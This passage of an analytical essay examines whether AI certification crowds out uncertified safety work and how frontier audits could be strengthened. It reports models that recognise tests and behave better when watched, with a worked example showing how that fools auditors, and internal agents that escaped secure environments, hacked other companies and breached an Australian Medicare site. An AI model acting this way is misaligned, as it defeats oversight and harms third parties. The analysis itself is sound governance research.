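a₂ = (1 − γ(1 + b))/(1 − γ²).

These solutions hold when γ is between −1 and 1 and neither effort is negative. The table shows what happens when the bonus rises from 0 to 0.5.

| How the tasks interact | γ | Certified effort | Uncertified effort |
|---|---|---|---|
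| They compete | 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

The same bonus halves uncertified effort in one case and raises it by a sixth in another. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether certification crowds out other work. We also need to find out whether γ is positive and how large it is.

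Crowding out may be worth accepting. Each extra unit of certified effort displaces γ units of uncertified effort, so at γ = 0.5 the firm adds two units of certified effort for every uncertified unit it gives up. If both kinds of effort prevent harm to people outside the firm, the bonus will then increase total harm only when a unit of uncertified effort prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of certified effort.

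Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for the best reward. In this model, if a unit of certified effort is worth 1 to outsiders and a unit of uncertified effort is worth v, and the auditor measures certified effort accurately, the formula becomes

best bonus = 1 − γv.

At γ = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5 if outsiders value the two tasks equally, even though that bonus halves the uncertified work. If they value uncertified work twice as much as certified work, the best bonus is zero. If they value it three times as much, the best bonus is negative, so customers who cared about the outcome would do better to discourage the certified work.

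A bonus for certified work is most likely to crowd out uncertified work when γ is close to 1, because the two tasks then take up the same hours and doing one doesn't help with the other. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of just over 0.11 is enough to end uncertified work altogether.

### Nursing homes after the government published scores

In April 2002 the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states, and extended the scheme nationwide that November. The scores covered only some aspects of quality, such as how many residents were confined to bed. Like certificates, they rewarded homes for the parts of their work that outsiders could see.

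Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other resources, which suggests that they moved effort toward the published measures rather than saving money on care.

In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu studied 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Lu compared the change in the pilot states after April with the change in states that did not yet have the scores.

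Two of the five published measures that Lu examined improved significantly. For example, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point from an average of 4.6 per cent. But inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per visit than they would have without the scores.

The additional citations were mostly for quality of life and administration. Aspects of care for which the government did not publish measures hardly changed. Lu suggests that work on the published measures may have improved some of this care while leaving nurses less time for the rest, so that the two effects cancelled out. For instance, a nurse who helps a resident out of bed more often might also notice a rash, but would have less time to organise a social event.

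These results cover only the first few months, before homes had much time to hire. A count of citations also doesn't measure how much each fault matters. Lu points out that the shift could be an efficient use of limited resources if the published measures matter most for residents' health. In written testimony to a Senate committee, she described the neglect of unpublished quality as "teaching to the test" but said that disclosure had helped to keep homes above minimum standards (Lu 2023, *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*).

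Nonprofit homes had fewer citations overall, but they responded to the scores much as for-profit homes did. An AI developer with a public mission therefore shouldn't assume its mission will protect its uncertified work.

A later study, Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025), found little crowding out after inspectors cited homes for any of 14 kinds of fault. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the cited area, but most had little effect, good or bad, on other areas. The main exception involved two paperwork duties, updating residents' assessments every three months and sending the data to the state within seven days. A citation for either one improved performance on both, as we would expect if the same staff and records serve both duties.

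The two sets of findings are compatible. In the model, a bonus changes uncertified effort by −γb/(1 − γ²), which is small if γ or b is small. Published scores can change what every customer looks at, while a single citation may carry only a modest fine. Chen and Dillender found limited effects even on the cited area when fines were low and criteria were vague, and a penalty that doesn't change effort on the target task can hardly reduce effort on other tasks.

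Publishing scores for certified work may also lower the value of uncertified work, because customers give it less attention. Suppose γ is zero, so the two tasks don't compete for staff, but buyers who see a certificate stop asking about everything else. If the value of uncertified work to the firm falls from 1 to 0.8 as a result, uncertified effort also falls from 1 to 0.8.

### Factory bonuses and school tests

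The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from individual workers. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, who could earn a bonus for each item they produced. The workers produced more, but quality fell. The bonus gave them a reason to take less care over each item. A company has more ways to respond to a reward than a worker does, since it can hire people or reorganise the work.

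Schools are closer to companies in this respect, and the results there are mixed. In 1996–97 Chicago began holding back low-scoring students and pressuring schools with poor results in maths and reading. The study behind Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* followed students in the third, sixth and eighth grades from 1993 to 2000 and compared the city's trends with those in other urban districts. Maths and reading scores rose sharply on the tests that counted, but did not rise comparably on a state exam that had no consequences. Teachers also shifted effort away from science and social studies.

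In Florida, pressure on schools to improve in maths and reading seems to have raised science scores too. The state graded schools from A to F, mainly on maths and reading, and an F brought the threat of sanctions. *The impact of high stakes testing on student proficiency in low stakes* (Winters, Trivitt and Greene, 2010) compared schools on either side of the cutoff for an F. Students at the F schools made substantial gains in science as well as in maths and reading, although the science test did not count towards the school's grade.

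In the University of Arkansas' *Research Finds High-Stakes Testing Doesn't Hurt Other Subjects*, Greene gives two reasons for the finding. Schools under pressure may train their teachers better and coordinate lessons, which helps every subject, and students need reading and maths to do well in science. Greene adds that subjects such as art could still lose out. Art uses less of what the tests reward, so it would have a higher γ than science in the model.

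The Florida study linked pressure in maths and reading to better science results. The economist David Figlio approved of its general method but told Education Week (2008) that this link was "a stretch", because other factors could explain the gains. For example, schools may have expected science to count in future and already started to prepare.

*Under Pressure*, a national study by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, also found no harm to science. It compared very similar schools that faced different risks of punishment because their states applied a federal law differently. Schools under more pressure moved time towards specialist teachers in the tested subjects and away from whole-class teaching. Even so, the effects on reading, maths, science and students' enjoyment of learning were positive or neutral.

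### ISO 9000 and new ideas

Under ISO 9000, a firm defines its processes and follows them consistently. This may help it improve what it already makes, but research into something new rarely follows a defined process. Benner and Tushman tested this idea in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), using 20 years of patents and ISO 9000 certificates from the photography and paint industries. They classified each patent by how much it built on the firm's existing knowledge. Firms with more certified processes produced more patents that built on what they already knew, and these patents made up a larger share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that work based on existing knowledge crowds out exploration.

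However, the share of familiar work can rise without a drop in exploration. If a firm goes from 10 familiar and 10 exploratory patents to 20 familiar and 10 exploratory, the familiar share rises from half to two-thirds, but the firm explores as much as before. Selection could also explain the result, since a company that wanted to cut costs might have sought certification and reduced exploratory research for the same reason.

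The result matters for AI safety because much of the work is exploratory. Researchers still have to invent some of the tests they need, and they can't write a reliable procedure for inventing them.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the goal

Certification can fail even when a firm honestly meets every requirement of the standard. Cihon and colleagues use the term means-ends decoupling for cases where meeting the criteria doesn't achieve the certificate's purpose. For instance, the job-screening firm's test plan requires the tool to agree with experienced recruiters on 85 per cent of test applications. If those recruiters undervalue people with career gaps, the tool can pass by making the same mistake. More audits would not help, because each one would correctly confirm that the firm had met its target.

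Cihon and colleagues describe several ways certification requirements can keep firms from adopting better practices. A requirement may be too uniform or go out of date. If a standard required every firm to use a particular dataset because it represented different groups well, firms would have to keep using it after a better one appeared. Criteria can also be so rigid that they prevent a firm from trying a better solution.

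Another way is the waterbed effect, in which reducing a problem in one place increases it in another. Cihon and colleagues give the example of an AI system that needs more computing power to meet a performance standard, and so uses more energy and harms the environment. The job-screening firm could cause the same effect by moving a risky feature from its certified tool to the video-interview product, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certified tool would become safer, but applicants would face the same risk.

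Nursing homes may reduce their number of residents during inspections. Chen and Dillender found that temporary discharges rose by 4 per cent on the peak day, mostly because homes sent residents to hospital and took them back within two weeks. New admissions fell by 9 per cent. Both changes left more staff for each remaining resident while the inspectors were there, but hospitals had to look after the residents sent to them.

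Cihon and colleagues recommend less emphasis on rigid rules and more on a company's culture, so that staff do the right thing in situations the rules don't cover. That could reduce means-ends decoupling, but auditors would find it harder to agree on whether a company had passed.

### A safety team's hours

For a frontier developer, γ depends on whether a safety task can use the staff and records that an audit requires. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls include data records, test plans, monitoring and a way to report incidents. The table gives plausible effects, judged rather than measured, on four tasks that go beyond those controls.

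| Task | What it shares with the audit | Likely γ |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an unexpected failure after release | Monitoring logs, incident reports and a list of who is responsible | Negative |
| Repeating an old safety test on a new model | Past test plans and results | Negative |
| Designing a new test for dangerous capabilities | Some records, but also scarce specialists | Uncertain |
| Research into how a model reaches its answers | Very little beyond the budget | Positive |

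Suppose a ten-person safety team spends 4,000 hours a year designing tests for dangerous capabilities, and preparing for the audit takes 1,200 hours. If all of this comes out of test design, that work falls 30 per cent to 2,800 hours. But if better records save the test designers 500 hours searching for old results, they have the equivalent of 3,300 hours. If the certificate also brings in enough business to pay for another person, who spends half of a 1,600-hour year on test design, the total rises to 4,100 hours, slightly more than before the audit.

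The loss of testing will be larger if the developer can't hire more specialists. A specialist in biological risks may be hard to replace at any salary, and each hour they spend collecting screenshots for an auditor is an hour they can't spend testing. Having a compliance officer collect the screenshots would cost the developer money but take up little of its specialists' time.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, so that a reward for the first job doesn't distract the person doing the second. An AI developer could do this by having compliance staff, rather than researchers, handle the audit. The two groups would still compete for the company's budget, though, and the researchers might lose the benefit of shared records. If compliance staff wrote up the tests without talking to the people who ran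 them, the records would also be less accurate.

An employer can also restrict how people spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this most useful when the work that matters is hard to measure. For example, a developer could reserve 4,000 hours a year for designing capability tests and forbid managers to reassign those hours before an audit. This would protect the time but not guarantee that the tests were good.

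Frontier developers do not appear to have published the time records that would show how audits affect their safety teams. A developer could compare the hours its team spent on uncertified work in the three months before and after an audit with the hours from the same months of a year without one. If the hours fell below that year's level before the audit and rose above it by the same amount afterwards, the audit would have delayed the work without reducing it.

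## Which AI safety practices no certificate covers

Frontier developers publish little about how their safety teams spend their time, but a lot about what they test, promise and report. We can use this to check whether they neglect the work that no certificate covers. Eight practices are enough for a rough test: dangerous-capability tests, alignment assessments, protection of models from theft by governments, oversight of models used inside the company, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, written safety cases, and commitments to halt development at a danger threshold.

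ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 might require a given practice, require only a process that could lead to it, or not cover the subject at all. A general duty to assess risks could lead to almost any practice, so it counts as such a process here only if the framework also has a requirement on that particular subject.

This section sorts neglected practices into three grades. A practice is "not done" if developers skip it or have dropped it. It is "done unevenly" if only some developers do it, or if developers do it for only some risks. It is "done but unchecked" if developers say they do it and no independent party has confirmed this. This third grade can be serious, since many American defence contractors that vouched for their own security turned out to be wrong.

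### Two scorecards and two sets of legal duties

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 shows that each company met them. The average score was 53 per cent, and companies ranged from 83 per cent (OpenAI) to 13 per cent (Apple). A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public document from the company. The company may still have acted, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly.

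For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers from A to F, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement on the subject. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is.

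Some of the eight practices are already legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about the most serious safety incidents.

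The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks before they release a model and to report their findings to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the code and SB 53, neither of which leads to a certificate.

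### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have a test plan and criteria but lets the developer choose the tests. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 do not cover these tests at all.

The leading developers run these tests anyway. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and tests each covered model before deploying it. It publishes details in system cards, which developers release alongside new models. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its use of outside testers. The institute also praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own.

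Even these two companies got only a C+ for risk assessment, as did Google DeepMind. Four of the nine developers got an F, and xAI, which got a D−, had no data on AI research abilities. Wang and colleagues had found capability testing similarly uneven in 2024, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk named in the White House commitments.

A model that does badly on a test may still be dangerous, because a user with better tools or instructions might get it to perform better. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran its tests, but not that a model that scored below a threshold lacks the ability being tested.

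An alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users or pursues aims its developer did not intend. The certificates cover these assessments no better than they cover capability testing, and developers again do them unevenly. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

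Alignment is also getting harder to measure. OpenAI reports that each new generation of its models is more likely to recognise when it is being tested, according to FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Newer models also adapt their answers when they detect a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news tracker *AI safety*.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 per cent of tasks when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave on 1 per cent of all tests. If the next version recognises 96 per cent, that figure will fall to 0.2 per cent. The developer could truthfully report a fivefold improvement on its tests, and an auditor could confirm it, although the model would behave as before outside them.

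System cards don't fill all the gaps that certificates leave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that they became less transparent about their models in 2025. No standardised data exist for tracking progress on qualities such as fairness and privacy. A reader can learn a lot about one model from a long system card but may still be unable to compare it with a competitor's model.

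### Guarding a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Of the eight practices, protecting the weights is among the closest to what existing certificates cover. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both deal with access to data and monitoring of computer systems. However, both require only a process. The company decides which attackers to keep out, and neither framework requires defences that could stop a foreign intelligence service. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, and companies cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27090, ISO's first guidance on AI security, according to AI Era.

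OpenAI says it encrypts its weights and requires more than one person to approve access to them. It cites SOC 2 audits and ISO/IEC 27001 certification among the checks on its security. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists only products that customers use, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the Codex coding assistant. An outsider can't tell from this list whether the audits or the certification cover the computers where researchers train and store unreleased models.

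The 16 companies that Wang and colleagues assessed scored lowest on weight security. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed about 21 per cent.

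The low scores are weak evidence that developers leave their weights unprotected, because companies have good reason to keep their defences secret and some of the 11 do little model development. The leading developers clearly do some security work, but nobody outside can say whether it would stop a determined government. The public evidence supports rating protection against states as "done but unchecked" at most.

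### Models at work inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, sometimes without the safeguards in customers' versions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover internal use because an unreleased model can still do harm. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on monitoring AI systems and keeping them to their intended use, but they apply only to systems within the certificate's scope. The monitoring that ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 call for might catch some of the same misbehaviour, but it has the same limit, and all three standards require at most that the developer have a process.

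This risk has already led to real incidents, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

AI developers oversee their internal models unevenly. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess such risks before it uses a model widely inside the company. It also notes that Google DeepMind has added internal use to its safety framework and that Z.ai has taken some precautions.

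### Reporting incidents and protecting staff who speak up

All three frameworks require a process for dealing with incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan how it will tell users about them, and ISO/IEC 27001 requires it to prepare for security incidents and stay in contact with the relevant authorities. SOC 2 auditors examine whether the company responds to incidents and informs the right people. None of the frameworks sets a deadline for notifying people who have no relationship with the company but have been harmed by its model.

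Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The EU code also sets deadlines for reporting serious harm and security breaches. But some troubling incidents fall outside these categories.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that large numbers of OpenAI agents had edited a German wiki about coding. They reportedly made more than 15,000 edits (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, although it had reportedly known for weeks. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly supports this, noting that the incident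 doesn't fit neatly into either of the EU code's categories. Still, OpenAI could have told the people who ran the wiki without such a standard.

Developers report incidents unevenly, and mostly at their own discretion. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Developers had rarely shared safety information with governments before this. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the US government non-public safety information.

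Some incidents come to light only because an employee speaks up. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to give staff a way to report concerns. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to requiring one of the eight practices itself, but the standard covers protection against retaliation only in its implementation advice. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a reporting channel for security events, and the AICPA mentions whistleblower hotlines as one way to meet the SOC 2 criteria. SB 53 goes further by barring developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

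In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI invites staff to report AI safety concerns and retaliation. But unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't fully address a complaint about executives. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar gap at Meta, which has a reasonable written policy but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. It found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai. An auditor could read each company's policy in an hour, but would have to interview employees in confidence to find out whether they felt safe using it.

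### Safety cases and promises to stop

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model that can find flaws in software, the developer might argue that its safeguards block criminals, present the results of attempts to get around them, and say what new evidence would change that conclusion. None of the three frameworks requires a safety case. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments and test records that could serve as evidence, but not an argument connecting them to a conclusion.

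OpenAI does something close to this. Before it deploys a covered model, it writes down why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the company's leaders can override it, so there is no binding check on the practice. There is too little public evidence to grade the other developers confidently.

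A commitment to halt is a promise to stop developing a model if it crosses a stated danger threshold. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 contain nothing about when to stop training a model, though ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to check a system against criteria the company sets before putting it into use. In a submission that appears in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI commits not to develop a model with "Critical" capabilities further until it has sufficient safeguards.

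The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers also object that many thresholds are qualitative. An auditor could check a promise to stop training if a model scored above 60 per cent on a named test, but not a promise to stop if the risk became unacceptable.

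A developer may also stop work on a model without having firmly promised to. According to FORSMILE, OpenAI said on 30 November 2026 that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, and it proposed common limits on the capabilities of superintelligence. One reported halt doesn't make up for four weakened pledges, because a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

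| Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Process | Nothing | Nothing | Done unevenly |
| Alignment assessments | Process | Nothing | Nothing | Done unevenly |
| Protection of weights from states | Nothing | Process | Process | Done but unchecked, at best |
| Oversight of internal models | Process, if in scope | Process, if in scope | Process, if in scope | Done unevenly |
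| Incident reporting | Process | Process | Process | Done unevenly |
| Whistleblower protection | Requires a channel, only advises protection | Process, for security events | Process | Done unevenly |
| Written safety cases | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Done but unchecked at OpenAI, unclear elsewhere |
| Commitments to halt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Mostly weakened or dropped |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so the last column may soon need revising.

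### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

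OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

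OpenAI had plenty of attestations at the time. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a related privacy certificate. OpenAI also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which was probably very new in June. EFROS, a site that tracks suppliers' compliance, found no such certificate in May 2026, but another tracker, stackposture.pages.dev, listed one on 10 June, nine days before the breach.

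None of these attestations clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The SOC 2 report and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate cover products for customers, but this agent was internal. SOC 2's privacy criteria address notifying people about breaches, but only for personal information the company itself handles. Here the server belonged to someone else, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken personal data.

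It is less clear whether ISO/IEC 42001 covers the incident. OpenAI describes the scope of its certificate as its "consumer and business AI products and models", which might or might not include an agent in an internal test. Even if it does, the control on incidents concerns what a company tells its users, and Services Australia was not a user. An auditor could later check whether OpenAI had followed its own incident plan and, if the plan didn't cover third parties, might recommend an improvement. Because the certificate is so new, this might not happen until the first surveillance audit, around the middle of 2027.

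The legal duties under SB 53 and the EU code might not have helped much either. A critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so the breach probably did not qualify. The EU code's reporting deadline for serious security breaches might have applied, but it is unclear whether it covers an internal agent that attacks a server in Australia. Either report would have gone to authorities in California or the EU rather than to the Australian government.

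A deadline for giving notice would also have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. If the company discovered the breach on 12 August, 54 of those days had already passed, and a 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before the email. To shorten the first 54 days, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents while they were running or review the records much sooner.

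OpenAI emailed Services Australia within about a week of the Reuters story on the German wiki. It may have been about to write anyway, but if the story prompted the email, the press did more to speed up disclosure than all of OpenAI's attestations.

### Is the missing certificate to blame?

No certificate fully requires any of the eight practices in the table, so the table can't show how certification affects a practice. It does show that developers neglect some of the practices much more than others, even though certificate coverage is nearly the same for all eight. For example, developers run capability tests but retreat from promises to halt. A missing certificate can't explain that difference, since no certificate requires either practice.

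The comparison closest to a test of the theory goes against it. Existing attestations cover weight security better than capability testing, yet Wang and colleagues gave weight security their lowest scores. By contrast, all 16 companies published reports on what their models could do, which no certificate requires. The researchers attribute this to market forces, because a report on a model's abilities also advertises the model. These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, and secrecy is more justified for security than for capabilities, so the contrast weakens the theory but doesn't refute it.

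Developers also had other reasons to take up uncertified practices. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed and well before SB 53 or the EU code. Neither a law nor a certificate can have directly prompted it, so researchers' own concern and the company's reputation are more likely explanations. Law seems to have mattered more later. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

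The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also did better on the White House commitments, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports but does not issue certificates. However, its members include some of the richest AI developers, which could afford more safety work whether they belonged or not.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank highest in the Future of Life Institute's index. CEPA lists the first two, along with Google's cloud business, as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Money and a large safety team could explain the overlap, since both help a developer pass an audit and impress expert graders.

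Some practices may be neglected for the same reason that no certificate covers them. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model is aligned, and models that recognise tests make this harder. OpenAI calls its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. A standards committee can't write a clear pass mark for something the leading developers can't measure, and a developer's managers will find it hard to decide how much work is enough. A certificate issued anyway would probably reward paperwork. Safety cases have a similar problem, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

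Timely incident reporting is easy to audit. A standard could require a company to notify affected outsiders within 15 days of discovering a breach, and an auditor could check the dates in the company's incident log. Reporting channels for whistleblowers are nearly as easy to check. Developers probably neglect these practices because disclosure is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits, rather than because they are hard to measure. A certificate could plausibly make a difference, provided that large customers demanded it and it covered internal models.

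A developer that keeps a commitment to halt while its competitors continue may lose its lead and its investors. If a certificate for keeping that commitment brought in $50 million in extra sales and a six-month pause cost $5 billion, the developer would give up the certificate, even if the threshold for halting were clear and the auditor honest.

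## Bringing uncovered practices under outside checks

An ordinary auditor who reads documents for four days could check whether a developer reports incidents on time, but couldn't judge whether it tested a model properly or what its agents do inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of audit for frontier developers. Outside experts would see confidential information, check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but the proposal is specific enough to judge on its merits.

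### Four levels of assurance

The auditor would look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A developer might control its public chatbot well while an internal version, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, poses most of the risk. Brundage and colleagues call being misled in this way an abstraction error. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and an audit at a higher level can rule out more of these errors. The costs below are their loose estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

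| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff across departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
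| 3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, and major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and sites at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every agent it uses internally. At level 1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy and mostly takes the developer's word that staff follow it. At level 2, the auditor picks some agents, reads their logs and asks engineers what happens when an alarm goes off. At level 3, the auditor can look at any agent at any time. At level 4, the auditor also checks that no computers are running undisclosed agents.

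Current practice goes no higher than level 1, largely because developers decide what outsiders see. Developers usually give testers access under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of tests and what the testers publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become feasible in 2026 only if the industry invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

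Levels 3 and 4 are much harder because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. One way to check is to account for the company's computing power. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for training what a bill in Congress would call a frontier model. Suppose a developer's chips can perform 10²⁷ operations a year. If its records account for 98 per cent of them, the missing 2 × 10²⁵ are too few to train such a model. If the records cover only 85 per cent, the missing 1.5 × 10²⁶ are enough to train one secretly. But nobody can yet prove reliably, at that scale, what a company's chips were doing.

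Secrecy also makes auditing difficult, because the information that would convince a sceptical auditor is often what a spy or competitor wants. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a protected environment in which neither the tester nor the developer has to reveal its secrets, but only on small models. Monitoring also has to continue after the audit, because an engineer can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry model weights out on a USB stick.

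### Who would audit the auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would approve the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries, which matters when AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

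The body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reach the same conclusion. This is a stronger check than reading the first auditor's file, which may look complete even if the work was poor.

The proposal also addresses the problem seen in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors chosen and paid by the polluters reported false readings. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. At lower levels the developer could still pay, but an auditor should not depend heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning threshold is 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees coming from a single client. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent from each, so it would need other clients or a looser limit.

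### From a promise to a criterion

If a developer promises to "test our models for dangerous capabilities before release", an auditor could fail the developer only for running no tests at all. To make the promise auditable, somebody has to specify what it leaves open.

| What the promise leaves open | A possible criterion for hacking ability |
|---|---|
| Which models | Every new model, and every existing one that gets new tools, before outside release or internal use as an agent |
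| Which tasks | 400 network break-ins of set difficulty, fixed in a dated plan before testing starts |
| How hard to try | Refusals switched off, the best available tools, 50 attempts at each task |
| What result counts | No release without extra, tested safeguards unless the developer can show with 95 per cent confidence that the model solves fewer than 20 per cent of such tasks |
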